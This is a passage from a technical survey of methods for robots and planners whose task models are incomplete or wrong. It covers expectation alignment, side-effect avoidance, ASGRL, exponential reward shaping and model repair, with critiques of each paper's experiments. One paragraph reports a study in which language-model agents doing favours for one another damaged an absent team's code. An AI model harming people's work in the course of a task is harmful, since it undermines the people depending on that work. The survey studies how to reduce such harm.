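1. In the user's model, find the states that no optimal policy visits. Any state the user wants to avoid must be among them.
2. Find the states that every optimal policy visits. Any state the user wants the robot to visit must be among these.
3. In the robot's model, look for a policy that avoids the first group and visits the second.
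4. If there is none, ask about the states that cause the conflict, then try again.

Inferring these wishes directly from the reward would be less reliable, because people sometimes reward intermediate states as hints and may not penalize a state they think the robot can't reach.

In tests on small grids, the method asked an average of 1.4 to about 14 questions, and even the largest grids took under four minutes. The baseline, a simplified form of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as evidence about the intended one, violated between about one and six expectations on average. The comparison is uneven because the baseline could not ask questions and left out the inference step of the original. The new method is guaranteed never to violate an expectation only if it has the user's model and receives correct answers. The published equations also appear to contain an error. They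 require a wanted state to have a frequency of at least zero, which is true of every policy, so a working program needs a positive minimum.

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the serious restriction that the robot must know the user's model. Its robot has only a set of possible user models. In the paper's example, a tourist asks for a route to a museum and expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre, but the robot knows about the metro. The river crossing is a bottleneck in the tourist's model because every path to the goal goes through it. The robot collects the bottlenecks from all the possible models, works out which of them it can visit on one trip, and chooses questions to minimise the expected cost of asking.

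Uncertainty about the user makes this harder. If the set contained every conceivable model, each state would be a bottleneck in at least one of them, so the robot would have to treat every state as one the user might want it to visit. Checking whether the robot can visit k states in one trip also requires up to 2ᵏ copies of the environment's states, to record which of the k it has already visited.

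### Defining and avoiding side effects

A planner can also try to avoid unwanted changes without asking what the user wants. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define three kinds of side effect for STRIPS models:

- A fluent side effect is any fact that the plan changes although the goal did not ask for the change.
- A goal side effect occurs when another agent could have reached some goal before the plan, but can't afterwards.
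- A policy side effect occurs when the plan stops another agent from reaching its goal by the method it was going to use. The goal itself may still be reachable.

By the first definition, the correct five-step plan in the household model has six side effects: `has-key`, `holding(red)`, `charged`, `door-open`, `at-final-room` and `door-ajar`. All of them are necessary to reach the goal, but a count of changes includes them in the same way as a broken vase. This is why the other two definitions are based on what happens to other agents.

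The paper's main example is a robot truck that drips oil on every cell it crosses on its way to a factory. Animals can't enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. Driving straight to the factory blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three cells. If it chooses them well, the beaver can still reach the tree, and the raccoon can reach the fountain by a different route. The cleaning plan therefore has one goal side effect and two policy side effects.

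To find such plans, the program adds bookkeeping actions to the model, some of which carry a penalty. For fluent side effects, once the plan reaches its goal, the planner must check every fact that isn't in the goal. Each changed fact adds a penalty of 1, so the plan with the lowest total penalty changes the fewest of these facts. For goal side effects, the program saves a copy of the final state. The planner then plans for each of the other agents in turn, starting from this copy, and adds a penalty for every goal that the agent can't reach.

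The experiments had twelve problems. The table compares three of them, along with the planning times for the ten problems that had no duplicated objects:

| | Ordinary plan | Fewest changed facts | Fewest blocked goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil truck | 17 changes, 3 goals blocked | 13 changes, 3 goals blocked | 1 goal blocked |
| Floor tiles, first problem | 6 changes, none blocked | 2 changes, 1 goal blocked | None blocked |
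| Storage, third problem | 14 changes, 2 goals blocked | 10 changes, none blocked | None blocked |
| Planning time | Up to 0.5 seconds | 6–20 seconds | 14–97 seconds |

In the floor-tile problem, the plan that changed fewer facts was worse for the other agents. Protecting their goals directly worked better, but someone has to list those goals first. Irrelevant objects in the model also slowed the search for the plan with the fewest changes. Tripling the objects in the storage problem increased the search time from 7 seconds to 164, while ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds. The method also ignores agents that act at the same time as the robot, and goals that become impossible only after a series of later tasks.

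For a learning robot, these results apply only to the symbolic plan, since the policy it learns for a step may cause further changes.

### Planning models learned from data

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, expect incomplete goals to become more common as programs learn planning models from data. When one person writes both the model and the goal, they have to think about the relevant part of the world, and they know every fluent in the model. Someone using a learned model may not know what it contains or how the planner interprets a goal.

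But a learned model may also have a much larger vocabulary than a handwritten one, including fluents for side effects that the user never considered. A planner could then detect these effects before acting. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise list six reasons for an incomplete goal, and a planner that counts side effects can help with only some of them:

| Why the goal is incomplete | Does counting side effects help? |
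|---|---|
| The user doesn't think of the harm, such as a vase in the robot's path | Yes, if the model has a fluent for it |
| The user misunderstands a fluent, such as how small an object must be to count as `small` | Not reliably |
| The user doesn't know that the model has a relevant fluent | Yes |
| The model has no relevant fluent | No |
| The model wrongly shows the harm as impossible | No |
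| The user expects the planner to apply common sense | Partly, because it avoids changes without knowing which ones matter |

This position paper has no experiments on learned models, and the oil truck's model was handwritten to include oil. It is uncertain whether a program would learn such fluents, particularly if it learns only what helps with its own tasks.

### Side effects of an agent's incomplete knowledge

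An agent can also do harm when the user has asked for the right thing. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The cars were meant to avoid obstacles, but they lacked the knowledge, which the developers later added, that edging forward would scare the birds away. Other problems appear only in a new setting. The danger that a robot vacuum cleaner would catch the hair of someone lying on the floor emerged only after the product went on sale in Asia.

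One remedy is to learn a penalty for side effects from human feedback, while still giving the task priority. The agent first finds the highest reward it can expect for the task. It then looks for the policy with the smallest penalty that gives up no more of this reward than the designer allows, an amount called the slack. Suppose a car's quickest route takes 10 minutes but splashes pedestrians, and a dry route takes 12. The car will take the dry route only if the slack is at least two minutes. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn against using this method where safety is critical, because the task always takes priority over avoiding side effects.

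A related problem arises when designers simplify a model on purpose to make planning faster. According to *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019), an agent with such a model may have to stop and replan in an unsafe place.

Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, try to make feedback easier to give. Their robot can ask a person to approve an action, correct it, rank two actions or demonstrate a safe one, and it can also track the person's gaze. It groups similar states and asks more questions in groups where earlier answers contradicted its predictions. To choose the form of a question, it considers how much effort an answer takes and how likely the person is to give one.

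The method assumes that answers are accurate and that the robot's model includes everything the robot needs for the task. It could therefore apply to the household's backup battery, since the robot can drain it and still succeed, but not to a missing fluent for the robot's own charge, which it needs to finish the task.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

Suppose the robot scratches a wooden floor by dragging the ladder across it, and neither the user's model nor the robot's has a fluent for scratches. The goal-query method never includes a question about the floor, because its questions come from a list of fluents. Its guarantee still holds formally, since G* can contain only fluents that both models share. The methods of *Expectation Alignment* and of Tulli and colleagues use questions about states, but the robot's model represents a scratched floor and an intact one as the same state. The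 planner that counts changed facts also misses the scratch.

Mechergui and Sreedharan reply that other methods can relax the assumption of a shared vocabulary. In the later paper, they allow the user's states to be a simplified version of the robot's. Both approaches help when either the user or the robot has a concept that the other lacks, but here neither has it.

Learning from feedback is a partial exception. If the user complains about the scratch, the robot can learn to avoid dragging things on wood, even without a concept of a scratch. But it must be able to observe the conditions that lead to the harm. Suppose a car's state doesn't record puddles, a certain street has one 30% of the time, and a splash carries a penalty of 10. The car learns an average penalty of 3 for the street. Depending on the slack, it either always avoids the street or always takes it, whether or not there is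 a puddle.

Work with language-model agents also suggests that reports of actual harm can be more useful than a general penalty. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do one another favours, some of which damage the work of an absent team. Penalising harmful favours made the agents safer, but partly by making them less cooperative. An automatic check that reported errors in the affected code reduced harmful favours from 43.9% to 25.5%, or to 20.7% when it identified the change responsible. The agents remained just as willing to help. Such a check works only if someone has already written a test that the damage would fail.

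Klassen, McIlraith and Muise acknowledge that their planning methods need a rich enough vocabulary. They suggest having learning programs record more of each action's effects than a particular task requires. Drawing on earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues, they also suggest giving the user several different plans to choose from. A user who sees one plan that drags the ladder and another that carries it may think of damage to the floor, even though the model has no fluent for it. But the planner can't deliberately vary an effect it doesn't represent, so every plan it offers might scratch the floor. Comparing plans also takes more effort than some users can give.

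Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest changing the environment instead of the model. The user could lay a mat on the floor, and the robot could keep dragging the ladder without its model including the reason for the mat. This works only if the user can rearrange the surroundings and the robot's behaviour doesn't change so often that the mat ends up in the wrong place. The user must also have noticed the damage. A scratch is easy to see, but a household might not discover that its backup battery was empty until the next power cut.

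## Learning the task in spite of a faulty model

A robot can learn from a partly wrong model without anyone finding the faults first, as long as it gets a reliable signal of final success. In Approximate Symbolic-Model Guided Reinforcement Learning (ASGRL), Guan and colleagues take only a few facts from the model and have the robot learn several ways to make each of them true. *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Berg and Kudenko, 2023) keeps reward shaping but changes the potential so that it also works for long plans.

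### What the model has to get right

ASGRL does not need the robot to be able to carry out any of the symbolic actions. It uses the actions only as a record of the order in which the user expects facts to become true. Guan and colleagues call a model a minimally viable task representation if it meets three conditions:

1. A labelling function exists for the model's fluents.
2. The goal fluents are all true together only in states that really count as success.
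3. At least one successful run follows the order of facts in at least one of the model's plans.

For condition 3, a plan puts fact f before fact g if f is true in some symbolic state before the first state where g is true. A run follows this order if f is true at some moment before g first becomes true. Fact f need not stay true, and the plan sets no order between facts that a single action makes true together.

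The fuller household model meets the condition. Its plan with the red key makes `has-key` and `holding(red)` true, then `charged`, then `door-open`, then `at-final-room` and `door-ajar` together, and finally `at-destination`. No state of the house has both `door-ajar` and `at-final-room`, but the order only requires that both become true before `at-destination`, and in a successful run they do. The model's five other shortest plans fail in the house, which doesn't violate the condition.

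The robot does not know which plan is the good one, and testing every plan could take a very long time. ASGRL therefore uses landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan. If f comes before g in every plan, it also comes before g in the good plan, and so in the successful run that follows the good plan. The landmarks of the fuller household model have this order:

- `has-key` comes before `charged` and before `door-open`.
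- `charged` and `door-open` both come before `at-final-room`.
- `at-final-room` comes before `at-destination`.

`holding(red)` is not a landmark because some plans use another key. Guan and colleagues also keep only facts that appear in the goal or in some action's preconditions, which removes `door-ajar`. The robot therefore never has to be in the far room with the door still ajar.

In an earlier version of the paper, which calls the method SGRL, Guan and colleagues claim that the landmark order holds in all successful runs of a policy. Their argument supports this for only one run. For example, if the dock works without a key, a robot can recharge first, then fetch the red key and finish the task, even though the model puts `has-key` before `charged`. The landmarks are still safe to follow, but a better route may not follow their order.

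Meeting the conditions does not guarantee that a model is useful, either. A model with a single action that has no preconditions and adds `at-destination` meets all three in any house where the robot can reach the green cell. But its only landmark is the goal itself, so the robot still has to search for one distant reward.

### Several policies for each landmark

With a single policy for each landmark, the robot would still take the nearest key, or open the door with too little charge to go on. ASGRL instead learns k policies for each landmark and rewards them for ending in different detailed states. A policy z for the landmark f earns nothing until f becomes true. It then stops in some state s and receives

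R = 1 + α · ln p(z | s)

where p(z | s) is the share of all visits to s that came from policy z, and α is a positive constant. If no other policy ends in s, the share is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the reward is 1. If several policies end there, each earns less. The program keeps the second term above −1, so reaching the landmark always earns more than not reaching it.

Guan and colleagues illustrate this with a robot at the open door whose model has no battery. Suppose the robot already has the red key, the door is 8 steps away directly or 13 by way of the dock, and its detailed state records only whether it has recharged. Without the second term, the direct route is worth 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.923 and the dock route 0.99¹³ ≈ 0.878, so every policy learns the direct route. With two policies and α = 0.5, the values are:

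| How the policy arrives | Its share of visits to that state | Reward | Value from the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 or 2, uncharged, after 50 such visits by each | 0.5 | 0.653 | 0.603 |
| Policy 2, charged, if policy 1 never arrives charged | 1 | 1 | 0.878 |
| Policy 1, uncharged, after 150 visits against 50 by policy 2 | 0.75 | 0.856 | 0.790 |

Once policy 2 happens to pass the dock on its way to the door, it earns more reward for arriving charged, so it shifts to that route. Policy 1 then earns more for staying on the direct route. Neither policy has any information about why charge matters. The robot learns that later, when only one of the two ways of arriving leads to the goal.

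Guan and colleagues prove that a policy's value rises when it switches to states that no other policy reaches. In their proof, the reward for reaching the landmark is worth the same by every route, but discounting makes it worth less on a longer route. In the example, if the detour to the dock added more than 42 steps, policy 2 would earn more by sharing the direct route with policy 1 than by recharging, so neither policy would learn to arrive charged.

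A detailed battery gauge causes a different problem, because each charge level counts as a separate state. Suppose the robot leaves the key with 14 units of charge and reaches the door directly with 6. If it wastes one step on the way, it arrives with 5. Arriving with anywhere from 2 to 6 units takes less time than going by way of the dock, so three policies could each learn to arrive with a different low charge and never recharge. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that trivial details of the state can count as diversity and make learning inefficient, and they leave a remedy to future work. Without any gauge, the charged and uncharged arrivals would be the same state, and the reward could not distinguish them.

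### Choosing among the policies

A higher controller learns which policies work together. Its own state is the list of policies that it has run so far in the episode, and each episode goes as follows:

1. The program picks one of the landmark orders that the model allows.
2. For each landmark in turn, the controller chooses one of the k policies, at random to begin with and later mostly by estimated value.
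3. The policy runs until the landmark is true or its time runs out. If time runs out, the controller's estimate for that choice becomes 0 and the episode ends.
4. If the landmark is true, the controller moves on to the next one. When the goal facts are true, it receives the reward for success, and this value gradually spreads back to the earlier choices.

In the household, the three policies for `has-key` can each take a different key (red, yellow or green). The controller gives a low value to any list that begins with the wrong key, because the door policy then fails. With three policies for each of five landmarks, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations for each landmark order. Guan and colleagues found that learning from the success reward alone was hard, so they also gave the controller a reward of 1 for each landmark reached.

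Guan and colleagues state in their conference slides that ASGRL is guaranteed to produce a goal-reaching policy for every model that meets their conditions. "Goal-reaching" here means that the policy has some chance of success, though it may fail or take a longer route than necessary. The proofs also assume enough exploration, and the robot needs enough policies per landmark to include the useful one.

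A user who doesn't know what the model omits has no obvious way to choose k. Guan and colleagues therefore offer a second version that starts with few policies and adds more until it reaches a set maximum or finds no new end states. Because almost no two image states are identical, they group similar-looking ones into clusters and count visits to each cluster.

### Experiments with ASGRL

Guan and colleagues tested ASGRL in the household, in a Minecraft-like crafting world and in a platform game based on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which they call the Mario environment. They used two household models, so there were four faulty models in all:

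| Task | What the model omitted or got wrong | What a single policy per landmark learned |
|---|---|---|
| Household, fuller model | Only the red key fits; the door closes behind the robot | To pick up the nearest key |
| Household, smaller model | The lock, the keys, the battery and the dock are missing; the door closes | To open the door without recharging |
| Minecraft | The ladder takes several pieces of wood, but the model asks for one | To take one piece to the workshop |
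| Mario | The tube and a second, hidden key are missing, as is the fact that the ladder breaks after one use | To climb down the ladder and take only the visible key |

The baselines were:

- Plan-HRL, which learns one policy per symbolic action and follows the model's plans, as in the methods of Illanes and colleagues and PEORL.
- Landmark-HRL, which uses the same landmarks and controller as ASGRL but learns one policy per landmark, with no reward for diversity.
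- Landmark-Shaping, which learns a single policy with a potential equal to the number of landmarks reached.
- Goal-Q-Learning, which learns from the final reward alone.

Guan and colleagues ran each method ten times with different random seeds. Both versions of ASGRL solved all four tasks with what they call high success rates, while all four baselines failed. They plot these rates only as curves, but give numerical averages for two additional tests. In a version of Mario where the state was an image, ASGRL succeeded 90% of the time. When the symbolic model was accurate, ASGRL, Plan-HRL and Landmark-HRL all reached 100%.

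Landmark-HRL is the most informative baseline because it differs from ASGRL only in lacking the diverse policies. In Mario, going down the tube and climbing down the ladder both make `at-bottom` true, and `has-key` is true with either one key or two. Of the four combinations, only the tube with both keys leads to success. ASGRL learned policies for each alternative, and the controller chose among them.

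However, in the main version Guan and colleagues set k high enough to cover every end state, and a user with an incomplete model would not know that number. The second version also succeeded, which partly answers this objection. The experiments also don't quite test the example of the charged robot at the door. The only model without a battery, the smaller household model, also has no lock, so `door-open` is not one of its landmarks. Its first landmark is `at-final-room`, and each policy has to find the key and open the door before it receives any reward.

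### A potential that grows exponentially

Müller and colleagues give the agent a single policy over low-level actions, so it can skip any step of the plan. Potential-based reward shaping doesn't change which policy is best, however wrong the plan is, as long as the potential is zero at the end of every episode. They look for a potential that also speeds up learning when the plan is both faulty and long.

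The usual potential rises by the same amount at every plan step. Suppose an agent goes from a state with potential Φᵢ to the next plan step, with potential Φᵢ₊₁, and then makes n moves without further progress. Its discounted extra reward is

γⁿ⁺¹Φᵢ₊₁ − Φᵢ

which stays positive for as long as

n < ln(Φᵢ / Φᵢ₊₁) / ln γ − 1

The limit depends only on the ratio of the two potentials. With a linear potential, the ratio is 1/2 between steps 1 and 2 but 10/11 between steps 10 and 11. At γ = 0.99, this gives:

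| Progress in the plan | Linear potential | Exponential potential, base 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | About 68 moves | About 344 moves |
| Step 10 to step 11 | About 8 moves | About 344 moves |
| Step 15 to step 16 | About 5 moves | About 344 moves |

An agent with the linear potential is therefore worse off late in the plan unless the next step is very close. The extra rewards cancel over a complete episode, but an agent that has never finished the task has not learned that. It has learned only that late steps bring a small gain followed by steady losses, so it tends to avoid those steps.

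Müller and colleagues instead use

Φ(s) = R × b^step(s) / b^|P|

where R is the reward at the goal, step(s) is the furthest plan step reached, |P| is the number of steps in the plan and b is a constant base. Each step multiplies the potential by b, so the ratio is always 1/b and the agent has the same number of moves to find the next step wherever it is in the plan. The base has to be larger than 1/γ, which is about 1.0101 here, or a new step earns no positive reward even on the move that completes it. In a household test, agents with a base of 1.01 never solved the task. Larger bases led to success rates between 80% and 100%, with differences small enough to be noise, and Müller and colleagues chose 32.

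With a large base, early steps earn almost nothing. In a 16-step plan with base 32, the potential after the first step is 32⁻¹⁵ of the goal reward, or about 3 × 10⁻²³. This works in a Q-table, where the agent only needs to find the larger entry. A neural network would probably not pick up a reward that small, but Müller and colleagues used only tables, so they did not run into this problem. A base of 2 would shrink early rewards less, with about 68 moves at every step and a potential of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the goal reward after the first.

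### Four tests with faulty plans

Müller and colleagues compared their method with ordinary Q-learning, linear shaping and the published ASGRL program. In each test, they gave every method ten runs of 500,000 steps. ASGRL learned three policies for each landmark.

The Mario environment copied that of Guan and colleagues. The household environment was larger than theirs and had two locked doors that each needed a particular key, but the plan allowed any key for either door. For the third test, the researchers added ten useless steps to the plan that led the robot around the first room and left it in front of a key that opened nothing.

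In the last test, another Minecraft-like world, the agent had to harvest grass. It first needed a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, then a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and then iron shears. Stepping into a lake of lava ended the episode. The plan listed all the right steps but did not account for the inventory limit of one item of each kind. It began with collecting four pieces of wood, then making three planks, then two sticks, but the agent had to use each item before it could get another of the same kind.

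| Test | Q-learning | ASGRL | Linear shaping | Exponential shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | Solved the task | Usually slightly better than Q-learning | Usually slightly better than Q-learning | Usually slightly better than Q-learning |
| Household, any key allowed | Reliable in 40% of runs | More reliable than Q-learning | Reliable by the end | Reliable, and sooner than linear shaping |
| Household, ten useless steps added | Unaffected, as it uses no plan | Slightly slower than without them | Never succeeded | Highest success rate |
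| Minecraft, inventory limit ignored | Never succeeded | Never succeeded | One run succeeded, unreliably, near the end | All ten runs, reliably, after 150,000 steps |

The useless steps affected the two methods differently. ASGRL has to reach every landmark, so it learned the ten extra steps and kept carrying them out. Its best policy is longer than necessary even after unlimited training. Linear shaping lets the robot skip the extra steps, but they took up the early part of the plan, where the shaping rewards work best. When the robot reached the steps that mattered, it had fewer than ten moves to find each new one before the extra reward turned negative.

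In Minecraft, the plan breaks ASGRL's condition on the order of facts, because every plan requires the agent to collect wood again before it has made a plank, and no successful run does so. An ASGRL policy that tries to collect a second piece of wood runs out of time, which ends the episode. The agent with exponential shaping can make a plank from its first piece of wood and skip ahead to that step of the plan. It then has to discover for itself the repeated trips for wood that later tools require.

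This is the clearest evidence that shaping tolerates a kind of error that ASGRL does not. It is consistent with ASGRL's guarantee, which never covered such a plan. However, the evidence comes from only one task and one faulty plan, and the plan might have helped much less if its later steps had been as wrong as its first nine.

### Why the two papers disagree

Guan and colleagues found that plain Q-learning and ordinary shaping failed on every task. Müller and colleagues found that both methods worked in Mario, and that linear shaping also solved their household environment. Only the Mario results conflict directly, because the two teams' other environments differ.

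Müller and colleagues attribute the success of Q-learning to how quickly the agent stops exploring. In ASGRL, each policy starts by choosing all its moves at random, and the proportion of random moves is multiplied by 0.95 each time the policy reaches its landmark. For the two baselines without subtasks, Guan and colleagues instead multiplied the proportion by 0.995 after every episode, so it fell to 5% after about 600 episodes even if the agent had never reached the goal. Müller and colleagues gave every method the schedule based on success, under which the proportion reaches 5% only after 59 successes.

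How much the faster schedule hurts plain Q-learning depends on how the agent breaks ties between actions. While all its estimates are still zero, every action is tied for best. An agent that breaks ties at random keeps exploring whatever the schedule, but one that always takes the first action on the list almost stops exploring.

The potentials also differ. Guan and colleagues use the number of landmarks reached. Suppose the goal reward is 1 and the potential is not scaled to it. In the fuller household model, a robot about to enter the green cell has reached four landmarks. If the potential drops to zero at the goal, as the theorem requires, the successful move receives a total reward of 1 − 4 = −3. If it doesn't drop, the theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same. Müller and colleagues scale the potential so that it never exceeds the goal reward, and set it to zero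 whenever an episode ends.

They conclude that shaping handles faulty plans well if the potential is right. That may be true, but their experiments do not separate the effects of the new potential and the new exploration schedule. In Mario, plain Q-learning succeeded with the new schedule alone, so the potential may have made little difference there. A convincing test would combine Guan and colleagues' potential with the success-based schedule, and the scaled potential with the fixed schedule.

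Müller and Kudenko later found that shaping also depends on the agent's initial estimates, which could be another reason for the difference. They suggest a linear shift, which adds a constant c to the potential of every state except the final ones. This lowers the extra reward on each ordinary move by (1 − γ)c, so a designer can make moves without progress look worse than untried ones. Their paper does not settle the disagreement with Guan and colleagues, and no later study appears to have compared ASGRL with exponential shaping in a larger environment. Both teams' main results come from small grids, so it is unclear which method would work better with a real robot's cameras and motors.

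### What both methods still depend on

A user can't check ASGRL's condition before training. Confirming that a successful run follows the order in one of the plans requires a successful run, and a user who already had one would need the method less. If learning fails, the cause could be a plan in the wrong order, too few policies for a landmark, or too little training. Exponential shaping doesn't need this condition, but a bad enough plan could still make learning impractically slow.

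ASGRL also trains policies to reach bad states. In the door example, policy 1 is rewarded for arriving uncharged, and further training makes it do so more consistently. With two policies for the door, the controller at first picks this one about half the time. After 29 successful episodes, its exploration rate falls to the minimum of 5%, and if it then favours the charging policy, it picks policy 1 only 2.5% of the time. These attempts are harmless in a simulator, but each one strands a real robot. If the detailed state includes the household's backup battery, draining it also counts as a new way to arrive, and the controller's reward doesn't discourage that policy if the robot still reaches the goal. A shaped agent may also run out of charge while it explores, but it isn't rewarded for doing so repeatedly.

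Finally, both methods need a sound signal of success, but they get it from different sources. In ASGRL, the controller's reward depends on the model's goal facts, so its conditions require that those facts are all true together only in successful states. If the user writes the wrong goal, the robot learns the wrong task. Exponential shaping takes its goal reward from the environment, so if a plan stops just short of the real goal, the agent only loses some guidance for the last few moves. Neither method can correct a wrong environment reward.

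## Detecting and repairing a faulty model

ASGRL and exponential shaping help a robot learn one task despite a faulty model, but the fault remains when a planner next uses the model. Repairing the model takes more work at first but benefits every later task. The robot has to notice that something is wrong and trace it to a particular part of the model.

### Comparing predictions with results

Before each symbolic action a, a program can compute the facts that should be true afterwards, (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a). After the action, it applies the labelling function and compares the two sets. If the household robot has just gone through the door, the fuller model gives these results:

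| Fluent | Predicted | Observed in the far room | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| `at-final-room` | True | True | None |
| `door-ajar` | True | False | Remove the add effect |
| `door-open` | True | False | Add a delete effect |
| `at-starting-room` | True | False | Add a delete effect |

A single trip is enough to correct three errors, provided the labelling function is right. If a classifier labels a shut door as open, the program will wrongly change a line that was true.

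An action that never finishes is weaker evidence that the model is faulty. If the robot stands at the door with the yellow key and the door stays shut, `open_door` may lack a precondition, or the robot may not yet have learned the movements needed to open the door. SDRL could not distinguish these two cases, and dropped a subtask after training on it became unstable.

Some errors produce no mismatch. The household model wrongly requires a key for recharging, so the planner never sends the robot to the dock without one, and no prediction fails. The robot discovers the error only if it happens to reach the dock without a key and the label `charged` appears. Comparing predictions with observations therefore works best on models that are too optimistic, because following such a model leads the robot to try actions that fail.

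### Revising the plan behind a shaped reward

Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, let a learning agent correct its own plan. They used the flag-collecting maze of Grześ and Kudenko, with a model whose actions were correct but whose initial state listed flags that did not exist. If the model wrongly places flag C in room C, the plan includes a trip to fetch it, and every later state in the plan contains `taken(flagC)`. The agent can never match those states, so it stops receiving extra reward for progress at that point.

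The revision works as follows:

1. After each episode, the program updates its confidence in each flag from how often the agent has found it. The paper defines confidence as successes divided by failures, but its worked example gives a value of 1 after one success and no failures, which fits successes divided by attempts.
2. If the confidence is below 0.3, the program marks the flag for checking. Checks start only after a few hundred episodes, so that the agent has had time to practise.
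3. When the agent next enters the flag's room, it stops learning and searches, trying every action once in every cell. If it leaves the room or runs out of untried actions in a cell, the program moves it back to a cell that still has some.
4. If the agent finds the flag, the program restores its confidence. Otherwise it deletes the flag from the model, runs the planner again and computes a new potential.

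The search shows whether the flag is absent or the agent has just not learned to reach it, which a low success rate alone does not show. But it needs a simulator that can return the agent to an earlier state, and trying each action once is enough only if an action taken in a given state always has the same result.

Efthymiadis and colleagues ran each test ten times for 50,000 episodes, with one, two or three imaginary flags. Without revision, the agent did worse throughout the experiment than one with correct knowledge. With revision, it caught up after a few hundred episodes, and the pattern was similar with up to eight imaginary flags. The revising agent still took more steps in total than the agent with correct knowledge. Efthymiadis and colleagues report the results in graphs and give no single figure for the slowdown. The potential was zero at the end of each episode, so the best policy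 was the same for every agent, but the agent without revision did not find it.

Efthymiadis and Kudenko (2015), in *Knowledge Revision for Reinforcement Learning with Abstract MDPs*, do without the search. In place of a plan they use a small MDP whose states are rooms and collected flags, and its values serve as the potential. After each episode, the program adjusts the probability P of every transition in this MDP:

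- P ← P + α(1 − P) if the agent made the transition during the episode
- P ← P + α(0 − P) if it did not

A transition missing from the MDP is added with P = 1. With α = 0.1, the probability for a door that does not exist falls from 1 to 0.35 after ten episodes and below 0.1 after 22. The probability for a real door falls just as fast if the agent does not use it. This does limited damage in shaping, where a wrong potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but it would be a serious fault in a planner that relied on these probabilities.

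Their second test domain had a small flying robot search a building for a villain without being detected. In each run, the robot's knowledge of rooms, corridors and risks contained two to five random errors. Without revision, the robot took about 1,000 episodes to find the best policy on most of the four maps, and on one map it took more than 4,000 to start improving. With revision, it soon matched a robot with correct knowledge. By episode 15,000 all the agents performed equally well, including one with no shaping, so the errors had only delayed learning.

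This method also handled flags that the model had left out, but those flags were missing only from the guidance. The agent's state recorded every flag the agent had picked up, so the program already had symbols for the missing flags when it added the new transitions.

### Adding an action when no plan works

A robot may also face a goal that it cannot find a plan for using its model. *SPOTTER* (Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2021) plans for as long as it can and learns only when planning fails. In the main example, a ball blocks a locked door. The agent can pick up and put down objects, but its model does not specify whether an object will block something else after being put down, so no sequence of actions is guaranteed to clear the door.

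SPOTTER then goes through these steps:

1. The agent explores with low-level moves. After each move, the program applies the labelling function and checks whether the planner can reach the goal from there.
2. Once the ball happens to be out of the way, the planner finds a plan. The program works backwards through it to find the facts that each remaining part of the plan needs.
3. Each of these sets of facts becomes a subgoal with its own Q-table and a reward of 1 for making the facts true.
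4. The program looks for preconditions under which the learned policy is reliable. It accepts a set of facts if the average estimated value of the states that satisfy them is above 0.9.
5. The accepted facts become the preconditions of a new symbolic action, the subgoal becomes its effects, and the learned policy carries it out.

Sarathy and colleagues tested SPOTTER on three MiniGrid puzzles in sequence, with ten runs. The existing model could solve nearly every version of the first puzzle. The second added the ball, and the third kept the ball but set a goal in the far corner of the next room. SPOTTER learned to move the ball in the second puzzle and used the new action in the third with no further learning. It had 40,000 episodes in all, while three forms of Q-learning needed 800,000 to a million to converge, even though two of them could also use SPOTTER's ready-made programs for the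 existing actions. Sarathy and colleagues still expect ordinary reinforcement learning to overtake SPOTTER eventually on any single puzzle, because dividing a task into subgoals can make the route longer.

The learned policy is a table for one layout, so it would fail if the door moved by a single cell. The symbolic action is more general, but its first version is often narrower than necessary. When SPOTTER continued for 50,000 episodes on the second puzzle, one learner produced 9,049 different sets of preconditions, and the later sets tended to have fewer conditions.

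SPOTTER cannot add a fluent, and its test for preconditions can hide the need for one. Suppose 5% of the states with the right labels have too little charge for the new action, while the rest have a value of 0.96. The average value is 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912, so SPOTTER accepts the action even though it fails from one state in twenty. SPOTTER also assumes that the existing actions work as described, so it can add missing actions but cannot correct incorrect descriptions of existing ones.

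### Planning around the error

Repairing a faulty model is not always worth the effort. If a robot arm can't lift a dumbbell because it is heavier than the model predicts, the arm can still complete its task without a corrected weight if it can slide the dumbbell around an obstacle. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach with a method called CMAX.

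CMAX plans, carries out the first action and compares the resulting state with the model's prediction. If they differ, it leaves the model's predictions unchanged and raises the cost of that action in that state to |S|, the number of states in the environment. An ordinary step costs at most 1, so even a route through every state has a lower total cost than one penalized step, and the planner uses a penalized step only if no other route reaches the goal.

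CMAX is certain to reach the goal within |S|² steps if the robot always has a path there that avoids every step flagged so far. In a simulated pushing task with obstacles that the model lacked, CMAX succeeded in 16 of 20 trials. A planner that knew about the obstacles succeeded in 17, and ordinary Q-learning in 9. Two methods that tried to learn a correction to the model succeeded in 10 and 3, probably because they needed more experience than the trials allowed. On a real robot, CMAX moved the dumbbell behind the obstacle in 36 steps, compared with 26 for a light object that could go over the top.

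In a grid where the robot slipped on ice missing from its model, whether CMAX outperformed Q-learning depended on how much ice there was. With 40% ice, CMAX took 231 steps on average, while Q-learning took 1,220. With 80% ice, CMAX took 2,869 and Q-learning took 996.

Avoiding badly modelled steps doesn't work when every route includes one, as in the household door example. The first time the door closes behind the robot, CMAX would flag `pass_through_door`, even though the robot is in the right room. On the next delivery, every plan would contain a flagged step, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

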